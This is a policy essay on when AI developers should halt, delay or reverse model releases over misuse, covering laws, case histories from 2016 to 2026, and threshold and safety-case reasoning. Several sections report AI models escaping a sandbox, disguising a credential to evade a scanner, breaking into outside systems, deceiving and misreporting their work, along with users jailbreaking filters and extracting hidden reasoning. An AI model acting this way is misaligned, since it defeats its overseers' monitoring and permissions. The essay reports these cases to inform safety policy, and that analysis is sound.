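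The law can also lead a company to have one policy that the public discusses and another that the state enforces. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties and overlaps with its Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise handles its duties under California's law in separate documents. If a company broke a voluntary promise to halt a release, a court might therefore have to decide whether it had violated the law.

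California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm but well above nearly all documented misuse. The law covers only harm caused in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with weapons or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A fraud or spying campaign that people direct themselves would probably not count, however many victims it had. The law also treats a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so heavy misuse of a smaller model could fall outside it.

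New York came closer to a ban in June 2025, when its legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version the governor agreed to in December instead follows California's approach of publication and reporting, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original wording would have let a court consider evidence of misuse when deciding whether a release was lawful. But developers would not have known how much misuse made a risk "unreasonable", and OpenAI's condition for GPT-2 had the same problem.

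The US government can also stop a model through export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. It used them to interrupt access to Fable 5 in June 2026, without relying on either state's AI law.

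## What has actually stopped or reversed releases

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back, paused or shelved models at least six times. They said they acted because of what a model could do in tests or what it had done without permission. Neither company cited customers' misuse of an earlier model as the reason in any of the six cases. Other companies have withdrawn or restricted products after misuse, but most of these products generated images, video or voices that anyone could see or hear. These companies usually acted only after outsiders complained.

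### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Before giving its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It had never taken this precaution before. Later tests showed that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them without human help. On April 7, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) announced that the company would not release the model to the public. A small number of partners that maintain important software could use it, but only for cybersecurity.

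Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this, as a footnote in the same document states. The company's assessment under the policy found that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if everyone had access. Someone who knew only the policy would therefore have expected an ordinary release. The decision reflects well on Anthropic's judgment, but it also shows that the company's written conditions do little to help outsiders predict what it will do.

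Anthropic held back Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company had a chance to misuse it, and the reason it gave was the model's skill at hacking. It already knew that state hackers wanted to use its models, because it had exposed the espionage campaign of November 2025.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Anthropic had made wider access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. On June 9, 63 days after the announcement, it released Fable 5, which sends risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic based the decision on its own safety tests and on attacks by staff and outside testers. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the filters were "deliberately more conservative" at first, so some legitimate security and scientific work would also go to the weaker model.

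Anthropic released most of the model's capabilities but withheld the hacking and biology skills that had worried it. Mythos 5 stayed restricted, with no clear timeline for expanding access. Anthropic had announced a condition for going ahead rather than one for stopping, and it had not said in April how anyone could tell whether the safeguards were sufficient.

The US government interrupted Fable 5 three days after its release, in a move linked to a jailbreak. A jailbreak shows that somebody can get past a safeguard, but not that anyone has caused harm by doing so. The government therefore acted on weaker evidence than observed misuse, and much faster than the companies that have withdrawn products after confirmed harm to many people.

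### An internal model that left its sandbox

OpenAI's clearest example of stopping because of real use involved its own staff. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave the model to a limited group of employees and monitored what it did.

In one experiment, the employees told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but people had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries used the method it described.

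In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when needed. A monitor that checked one action at a time would have had trouble catching this, just as a classifier that reads one request at a time has trouble catching a person who splits a harmful task across several requests.

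OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing this account on July 20.

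OpenAI did not say how many situations it replayed, what share of the bad actions it caught, or what result would have kept the model switched off. One of the actions rated minor was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, but a rating that counted potential damage would have been higher.

Still, this is how a staged release is supposed to work. OpenAI limited access, found something its tests had missed, stopped, and fixed at least part of the problem before continuing. A developer could respond to misuse by customers the same way, but it would be much harder, because in this case OpenAI knew who all the users were and had full records of what the model did.

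### The Astra delays

OpenAI's next pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working through a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. No customer had asked them to do this, so it was harm the models caused on their own rather than misuse.

OpenAI immediately stopped its strongest models from working in research environments where they could run code or reach the internet. It said in August that it had also suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It cited both the incident and early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach OpenAI's Critical level for hacking.

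Before the incident, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The company then required monitoring in all such training and evaluation for its stronger models. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

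This 30-minute rule is much more precise than anything OpenAI has published about halting a release because of misuse. It specifies the trigger and the deadline, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But it applies to one activity inside the company, where a pause is far less disruptive than cancelling a product.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. Four days later, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests with attempted jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

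These results justify more confidence in Astra than in Sol, although OpenAI chose the tests itself. The jailbreak figure means that Astra complied with about one forbidden request in twelve, leaving other filters and monitors to stop those. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills at first, then expand access for defenders. It was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

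OpenAI also concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to the research that needed them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking for further directions.

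Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. If the comparison with the predecessor was decisive, the standard depended on how good the previous model was, and GPT-6.1 would have looked acceptable next to a worse one.

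NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company therefore gave up one version and about a month and a half, a real loss in such a competitive market but a much smaller one than abandoning the product.

A week before it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models. NPR reports that the pause followed cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards."

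It announced the resumption about a month later. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes training environments cut off from the internet. The company had its strongest models look for ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. This is a much harder test than replaying old failures, which OpenAI had done before restoring access to its internal model in the summer.

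Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after three incidents disclosed in July, Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the beginning of September.

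All these pauses happened within five months, so the companies are willing to accept some delay. They also had unusually good evidence, because when a model misbehaves inside the company, the company has the records, knows which model did it and can rerun the situation. A developer investigating misuse by customers often has none of these advantages.

### Products withdrawn after the public saw the results

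The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay learned partly from the people who talked to it, and some of them got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, sometimes by telling it to repeat their words. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day, blamed a coordinated attack, and promised to bring the chatbot back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. The misuse succeeded because of a design weakness that Microsoft could have discovered before the launch.

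In June 2019, an anonymous programmer withdrew DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, a day after the news site Motherboard wrote about it. He said people were too likely to misuse it, though the app had no obvious legitimate use to begin with. Copies continued to circulate after he stopped selling it.

The failure of Meta's Galactica, which is often mentioned alongside Tay, is better classed as model error than as misuse. Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, on November 15, 2022. The model wrote convincing articles that contained false claims and invented references, and Meta closed the demonstration two days later after harsh criticism from scientists. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained sarcastically that people could no longer have fun misusing it. Some users had indeed asked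 for absurd articles, but an honest student could also have received false information.

Companies have reversed other releases because of errors. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. Both cases show that a company can quickly withdraw a model or feature it hosts, so developers who leave a misused model in service usually can't claim that they lack the technical means to switch it off.

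Misuse of early voice cloning drew a clearer response. In January 2023, users of the anonymous forum 4chan began using software from the startup ElevenLabs to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. Within days, the company publicly acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases. It then limited voice cloning to paying customers, whom it could identify more easily, and released a tool for detecting audio made with its software, but it did not withdraw the product.

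A year later, someone used a cloned voice of President Biden in calls urging New Hampshire voters to stay home from a primary election. In March 2024, OpenAI described a model that could clone a voice from a 15-second sample, but held back general release because it could be misused, especially in an election year. By then, a company could consider the misuse of another company's product when deciding on a release, without waiting for its own product to harm people.

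Grok's image editor caused much more harm before xAI restricted it. xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026, about two weeks after people began using the editor on a large scale to undress real people in images. A spokesman for the British prime minister objected that this only turned an unlawful service into a premium one. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over the next two days. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced another on January 14.

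X announced only then that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, including for paying customers. Journalists soon found that Grok's separate app could still produce such images. The order of events suggests that governments forced the stricter measure. At its peak hourly rate, Grok would have produced about 186,000 sexualized images in a day, so each day of delay affected many people.

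The case of Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video generator, involved both misuse and a copyright dispute. In February 2026, ByteDance suspended a function that could imitate a person's voice from a photograph alone, after a Chinese video maker showed it working on him. Soon afterwards, realistic clips of film stars and famous characters spread online, Disney sent a legal demand, and the Hollywood studios' trade association accused ByteDance of mass copyright infringement. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards, and The Information reported in March that the company had postponed the worldwide launch.

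In this case, a company delayed a release because of how people had used the model. But the strongest pressure came from studios with lawyers and valuable property, and many of the clips might have been harmless apart from the copyright issue. People whose faces or voices appear in a fake have much less power to make a company delay a release.

### The European ban on nudification apps

The European Union's ban on AI nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on December 2, 2026. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act through an amendment that entered into force on July 27.

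The ban is a much stronger response to observed misuse than anything in companies' own policies. It applies whether or not one more app would add to the harm when dozens of others exist, so a seller can't defend a product by pointing to its competitors. A marginal risk test would allow every seller that defense, even though the apps together do great harm.

Lawmakers could be this strict because hardly anyone has a good reason to make a nude image of a real person without consent. They could not treat a general chatbot the same way, since most people who ask it for computer code or advice on viruses mean no harm. The ban came nearly seven and a half years after DeepNude, and it can't stop people from using open-weight models they have already downloaded.

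### Narrower changes and trusted access

Developers more often respond to misuse by changing one safeguard. Anthropic investigated six weapons projects, including one by the rocket builders in Yemen, and reported that it had used its findings to update its safeguards. It had also recently launched new classifiers for powerful explosives and weapons development.

Anthropic also began changing its defenses after Chinese companies found a way to copy Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude normally returns a reference to its reasoning instead of the full text. The companies saved that reference, opened a new session and got Claude to convert it back into the full text. A developer can fix a weakness like this without withdrawing the model, so continuing to sell it is easier to defend.

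Anthropic reached a broader conclusion in biology. One customer of a reseller relay used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for work with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-linked laboratory. The applicant proposed to identify genes that help the virus evade the immune system and to confirm that removing one weakened the virus in mice. Anthropic's classifiers let the application through because it focused on weakening the virus.

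Knowing which gene weakens a virus when removed can help one person make a vaccine and another work out which gene to preserve or strengthen. This case and the two involving toxins led Anthropic to conclude in September 2026 that it could offer frontier biology capabilities safely only through trusted access, in which it would check accounts and institutions and keep enough data to identify misuse.

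This is the clearest example of a developer using observed cases to argue for restricting a whole capability, though the cases are evidence of worrying and evasive use, not attempted attacks. Anthropic says it decided in June to put strong biology filters on Fable 5 because of its test results. It had banned several of the researchers in May, so the cases may also have influenced the decision, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

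Trusted access alone would not have stopped the orthopoxvirus application, because the applicant got what he needed from an ordinary model. Anthropic would also have to block similar requests from everyone outside the program. Many honest biologists would then have to prove who they are before getting help with routine work, and those without a well-known employer would probably find it hardest. Relays would have a new reason to buy or steal verified accounts.

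OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for Astra's hacking skills based on tests alone. Restricting a capability costs a developer less than cancelling a model, because it can still sell everything else the model does. This is probably why both companies chose trusted access when the evidence pointed to one dangerous area.

### Whether anyone has invoked a reversal condition

Apparently, no developer has yet cancelled, delayed or undone a release because observed misuse met a condition it had announced beforehand. Companies have reacted to misuse and have acted on conditions about capability, but they did not do both in any of the main public cases.

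| Case | Main cause | Who acted, and why then | Condition announced beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Misuse of a badly designed feature | Microsoft, after public anger | None known |
| DeepNude, 2019 | Likely misuse | Its creator, after press coverage | None known |
| Galactica, 2022 | Model error | Meta, after criticism by scientists | None known |
| ElevenLabs, 2023 | Misuse | The company, after fake clips spread | None known |
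| Grok image editing, January 2026 | Misuse | xAI, after governments intervened | None known for this harm |
| Seedance 2.0, February–March 2026 | Copyright, with some impersonation | ByteDance, after a demonstration and legal threats | None known |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability in tests | Anthropic, on its own judgment | None that required it |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | A jailbreak | The US government | None known |
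| OpenAI's internal model, reported July 2026 | The model's own actions | OpenAI, after monitoring its staff's use | None known |
| Anthropic's training and evaluations, summer 2026 | The model's own actions | Anthropic, after three incidents | None known |
| Astra, August 2026 | The actions of other models, and Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident | Yes, for capability |
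| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and exceeding its task | OpenAI, before the planned launch | No published limit |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | The models' own actions | OpenAI, after unauthorized access | None known |

The August pause comes closest. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it stopped some of Astra's training when it suspected the model might be at that level. But it had first paused because of the Hugging Face incident. It announced the Critical rating only after restarting the large run, and in the same statement it said the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay resulted from the written promise and how much OpenAI would have accepted anyway.

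Seedance is the closest example of misuse stopping a release, since ByteDance apparently delayed a launch because of what people had made with the model. ByteDance had not announced in advance that infringement or impersonation would delay a launch, and copyright was the main issue. xAI's framework allowed for shutting down a running system, but only to prevent a catastrophe, and the harm done with Grok's image editor was not catastrophic in that sense.

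Developers do enforce their terms of use against individual customers all the time, but a ban leaves the release unchanged for everyone else.

No developer has invoked a stated misuse condition to stop or reverse a release, but this is weak evidence that developers would ignore serious misuse, because they have hardly ever announced such conditions. OpenAI's statement about GPT-2 is the best-known exception, and OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse in that case. A company that keeps its rules vague can also respond to misuse without admitting that the rules required it to.

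Some cancellations also leave no public trace. A company might drop a planned feature because people had misused a similar one, and never mention the plan or the cancellation. Even the known cases often became public late. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 only after The Wall Street Journal reported it, and it described the pause of its internal model weeks after restoring access. If outsiders learn of only one cancellation in five, observed misuse could have led to as many as 13 cancellations without outsiders hearing of any, at 95 percent confidence.

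Hidden cases in which a developer stopped a release under a condition it had announced publicly are probably rarer. The developer would have a good reason to disclose that it had stopped, because keeping an expensive promise would make its next one easier to believe.

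## How much evidence should be enough

A developer considering a halt has to compare the harm that might follow a release with the benefits people would lose without it. Let $p$ be the probability that the release leads to a particular harm, $H$ the size of that harm in dollars, $r$ the share of it that halting would prevent, and $B$ the benefit that halting would cost. On average, halting prevents a loss of $prH$, so it is worthwhile when $prH$ is greater than $B$, or when

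$$p > \frac{B}{rH}$$

The table shows what follows if halting costs $100 million and prevents half of the harm.

| Size of the harm | Probability above which halting is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $200 million | None, since it would have to exceed 100% |
| $1 billion | 20% |
| $50 billion | 0.4% |
| $5 trillion | 0.004% |

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) applies the same test to burdensome precautions in general. They should reduce expected damage by more than the losses they cause, including losses from delaying beneficial uses. $B$ is the total loss across everyone, so it excludes revenue that merely moves to a competitor.

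### What one confirmed case changes

Suppose that, before anyone has found misuse, the developer puts the probability of the $50 billion harm at 0.1 percent. That is below 0.4 percent, so the release should go ahead. Investigators then confirm a case that they would be five times as likely to find if the danger were real as if it weren't. By Bayes' theorem, the developer should multiply the odds by five:

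$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 5 \approx 0.005$$

The probability rises to about 0.5 percent, which raises the expected loss that halting would prevent from $25 million to about $125 million, so the developer should now halt. If the worst possible harm were $200 million, the same case would not change the decision.

Many cases are much less informative than this. Among 10 million accounts, investigators will nearly always find somebody asking about nerve agents, whether or not the model could help make one. If they had a 50 percent chance of finding such a person when the danger was real and a 40 percent chance when it wasn't, finding one would raise the probability that the danger was real only from 0.1 to 0.125 percent. A second case as informative as the original would raise it from 0.5 to about 2.4 percent if the two were independent, but two cases involving customers of the same reseller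 relay may be little more informative than one.

The result also depends heavily on $r$. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, halting might prevent only 5 percent of the $50 billion harm, and the threshold would rise from 0.4 percent to 4 percent.

A short delay costs less than a cancellation. If a month's delay cost $10 million and still prevented half the harm, the threshold would fall to 0.04 percent, and the developer should delay even before finding a case of misuse. The month is worth taking if the developer uses it to repair a filter or finish an investigation, because a delay that changes nothing only postpones the harm.

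### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses as though they all fell on one person. But the company and its customers receive much of the benefit, while strangers may suffer most of the harm. If the company considered only its own costs, and courts made it pay for only a tenth of a $50 billion harm, its threshold would be 4 percent instead of 0.4 percent.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Both men think liability is necessary but not enough. A company also can't compensate people for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

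Some harms violate rights that other people's benefits don't outweigh. A developer shouldn't help someone make sexual images of a child, however much its other customers enjoy the image generator. The European ban on nudification apps follows this reasoning, since it applies regardless of an app's economic value.

The value of $p$ is also deeply uncertain. Suppose one expert puts the probability of the $50 billion harm at 0.01 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and nobody has the data to show which is right. The ordinary average of the two estimates, about 0.5 percent, would justify halting, but their geometric mean, 0.1 percent (ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher), would not. If both experts are equally credible, the ordinary average is the right one for calculating expected losses, so the more worried expert has far more influence on the result.

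In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues advised the US standards agency NIST against letting risk thresholds determine whether a model is released. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, and they think current estimates of both are too unreliable. They would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which specify what a model may be able to do before the developer needs stronger safeguards. Developers can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster.

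A developer could treat misuse the same way. It would use the rule in advance to decide which kinds of case should stop a release, then stop the release if one occurred instead of recalculating $p$ a week before launch. Executives under pressure to release could easily persuade themselves that $p$ was 0.3 percent rather than 0.5, but they would find it much harder to deny that an event they had described in writing had happened.

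### What investigators need to establish

A misuse case is strong evidence for halting the next model's release if investigators can establish four things: someone intended harm, the safeguards failed, the model made that person materially more able to cause harm, and the new model would add to the danger. Few of the cases developers have published meet all four conditions.

| Case | Intent to harm | Safeguards | Uplift | Relevance to a stronger model |
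|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-linked espionage | Clear | Failed for a time | Faster work with fewer people, in Anthropic's judgment | High if the model is better at hacking |
| Surveillance system in Mali | Clear disregard for legal limits | Failed | Claude did most of the engineering | High, since users could build more before a ban |
| Orthopoxvirus grant application | Unknown | Failed | A full draft in about an hour | High if the same filter protects a better biology model |
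| Russian front organization in Latin America | Clear | Ineffective against most of the use | Mostly help with paperwork | Low |
| Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills | Clear intent to break the rules | Held | None known from Fable | Favors release if the same safeguards remain |

Intent matters because a researcher's demonstration shows only that misuse is possible. But a case without proven intent can still expose a weak safeguard, as the orthopoxvirus application did.

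Foiled attempts matter too. Schuett and colleagues recommend that developers report near misses, in which a system could have caused harm but didn't. If a filter let four of an attacker's requests through before stopping the fifth, a developer who counted only completed attacks would miss most of what it could learn.

Uplift is usually the hardest condition to establish, because investigators don't know what the person would have done without the model. They could estimate it with a small uplift trial that uses the same task or a harmless substitute. The trial wouldn't reproduce the offender's skill or persistence, but it would be better evidence of uplift than the length of a chat log.

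Before release, the developer can test whether the same misuse would work on the new model. It could give the model, with its planned safeguards, the requests that succeeded on the old one and variations an offender might try next. The case would be a weaker reason to halt if the new model refused them all, and a much stronger one if it completed the work in fewer steps. The developer should also let testers use the new model to attempt the parts of the project that the old one couldn't do, since the new danger may lie there.

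### A standard that depends on severity and reversibility

The rule implies that a developer should require less evidence to halt a release when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo. The table states this as a standard that a developer could publish before a release.

| Kind of harm | Enough evidence | What to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Losses that victims can mostly recover, such as small-scale fraud | Many confirmed cases and a measured rise in losses | Usually only the accounts or features involved |
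| Lasting harm to individuals, such as sexual deepfakes | A few confirmed cases that got past the safeguards | The feature immediately, and its extension to the next model |
| Attacks on hospitals, utilities or governments | One well-documented case that meets all four conditions | Wider access to the next model's hacking skills |
| Deaths on a large scale, such as from an engineered virus | Capability tests alone, or one credible attempt that got past the safeguards | The dangerous capability, or the whole release if the developer can't separate it |

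Under this standard, xAI would have switched off Grok's image editing of real people as soon as it had confirmed a few cases of misuse, instead of keeping the feature for paying customers while governments decided what to do.

The standard requires more evidence about fraud partly because society can adapt to fraud. Karnofsky expects that early incidents might lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps with the same AI, and so limit the damage. Later improvements don't help someone who has already lost their savings, so the developer should still act against the people responsible. The case for requiring more evidence also fails if losses keep growing faster than the defenses improve.

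At the other extreme, a 0.1 percent probability of a $5 trillion harm would justify halting without any observed misuse. But the rule would let anybody block any release by imagining a large enough disaster. Karnofsky's requirement of a plausible threat model guards against this, because someone has to explain who would do the harm, what the AI model would contribute and why other obstacles wouldn't stop them.

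The threshold depends on whether the release can be reversed, as well as whether the harm can. Suppose that, if the danger is real, misuse will cause $1 billion of harm a year. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after three months, the harm is $250 million. If the developer publishes the weights and people use them for five years, the harm is $5 billion. With the same $B$ and $r$ as before, the threshold for halting is 80 percent for the hosted model and 4 percent for the open one. The 80 percent figure assumes that the developer notices the misuse within three months. If that takes nine months, as it did with the hacking campaign in Vietnam, the threshold for the hosted model falls to about 27 percent.

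Open-weight releases are the hardest case because the threshold for halting them is low, but very little evidence is available. A record of little misuse in the company's own app is weak evidence of what people will do with a model they can modify and run unobserved.

But Schuett and colleagues point out that open models also support research, let outsiders examine AI, and spread control over the technology. These benefits raise $B$, and $r$ is lower when people can already download comparable models. Schuett and colleagues recommend that developers assess risks more extensively before releasing a highly capable open model, and that they not publish the weights of a model more capable than all existing ones.

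That recommendation would make observed misuse useful. If an open model is released some months after a closed one of similar ability, the open model's developer can find out what people tried to do with the closed model. The developer should count blocked attempts as well as successes, because users of an open model can remove its safeguards. This would require companies to share evidence with their competitors, which they already do to some extent when they exchange leads.

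### A safety case with a threshold

The most detailed proposal for connecting evidence about misuse to a release decision is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose model, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer sets a threshold, $T$, in advance and has to show that the expected harm added by the safeguarded model does not exceed it.

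Testers first try to get the model to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they need. It then estimates the annual risk with and without the model. The uplift is the difference:

$$U = R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}$$

Each risk has the form

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty s(t)f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of serious attempts per year and $D$ is the damage from a successful one. The function $s(t)$ is the chance of success after trying for time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how long different people are willing to keep trying. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across these people.

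Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are 20 attempts a year and a success would cause $50 billion in damage. If the average chance of success is 0.01 percent without the model and 0.05 percent with it, the annual risk is $100 million without the model and $500 million with it. The developer compares the $400 million increase with $T$.

Safeguards reduce the risk by making misuse take longer. If an unrestricted model would give a novice a 10 percent chance of success after 100 days, and evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 160 days for the same chance, and some novices will give up before then.

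The developer keeps testing after release, partly because far more people are now looking for weaknesses. Its testers search social media and black markets for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed $T$, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating many deployments in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed $T$ because novices needed time to carry out their projects. A developer that found the jailbreak promptly would therefore have time to respond.

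A developer that waited for observed misuse would do much worse. If it needed the third month to respond, it would have only two months to notice somebody using the jailbreak. If campaigns take six months on average to discover, it would have about a 28 percent chance of discovering one in that time, even if the campaign began on the first day. For catastrophic harm, a working jailbreak should therefore be enough to trigger the response, even without observed misuse.

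Observed misuse would still improve the calculation. In the example, experts estimate how many people will try and how long they will persist. Confirmed attempts could show that these estimates were wrong. A developer that assumed 20 attempts a year and found 15 in three months would need to recalculate the risk, even if none had succeeded.

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Cautious assumptions can compensate for the uncertainty, but too much caution could produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The method also works poorly for attacks that take only a few days, or for harms that people can cause in many ways. The example covers novices with less than $30,000, so it offers little reassurance about state laboratories. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more people, which seems optimistic if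 everyone can read about it online.

### Tripwires

Karnofsky would set off the response earlier, when a model acquires a dangerous capability, which he calls a tripwire. The developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has that capability, and to delay the model if they aren't. He reserves tripwires for threats with a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of doing more than $100 billion. For comparison, he cites an estimate that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack did $10 billion in damage.

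Karnofsky sketches six tripwires. One is the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic biological or chemical weapon. Another is a dramatic increase in how fast people discover valuable software flaws. He presents the list as a starting point for debate and expects further research to add or remove some tripwires.

He would pair each tripwire with a limit eval, the hardest relevant test a developer could realistically run. For biological weapons, novices might try to use the model to complete a safe laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. If they succeeded, the developer should assume the model might well have the dangerous capability, because no harder practical test would remain.

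A confirmed attack could supply evidence that a limit eval can't. Limit evals rely on substitute tasks because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make and release a real weapon. If an untrained person had done so with a model's help, the developer would no longer need a substitute. Even a partial success should lead the developer to check whether its tests had underestimated the model. A tripwire would still apply without such an attack, because few people may want to commit one.

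Tripwires are less useful for harms that depend more on scale than on skill. Models have long been able to write convincing scam messages, so a tripwire for that ability would already have gone off. The relevant facts for the next release are how many people scammers reach and how much victims lose, which can be learned only by observation.

### When a developer may resume

Critics complain that developers publish conditions for stopping but not for resuming. They point to OpenAI's Critical level, at which the company may continue once it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has not published what would be adequate. Protection against theft of model weights is an exception, since RAND has defined five levels of security for it.

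In its latest pause, Anthropic has put the general release of new advanced models on hold so that safety and security can keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It has also delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This raises the same problem, because the date gives the company time to work but doesn't specify what it must achieve by then.

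OpenAI now argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing the most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It calls full safety cases a "north star" because it doesn't think AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Releases halted over misuse need similar documentation.

A company could set a specific condition for resuming a release. If it halted because a hacker had split an attack into innocent-looking requests, it could promise to resume only after outside testers had made 60 varied attempts with the same method and the new safeguards had stopped all of them. By the rule of three, the failure rate for attempts of that kind would then probably be no more than about 5 percent. The company would have to choose the number of attempts before seeing the results, based on how low a failure rate the harm requires.

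The bar for resuming a release should be higher than the bar for halting it. If one case of misuse pushes the risk just above the limit and a small repair brings it just below, the next case will stop the release again. Requiring a wider margin before resuming would make these reversals less frequent and give the company a reason to fix the underlying weakness.

### Whether misuse comes too late

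One objection is that the first observed misuse could be the catastrophe itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares this risk with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings, though nine successes in a row are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28 percent.

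The objection is correct about the worst harms, which is why the graded standard lets capability tests stop a release before anyone has attempted misuse. Observed misuse is still useful evidence because an attack usually requires preparation, and a developer may see somebody seeking a restricted virus or looking for a jailbreak months before any harm. These early signs could justify tightening access even when they fall short of proof.

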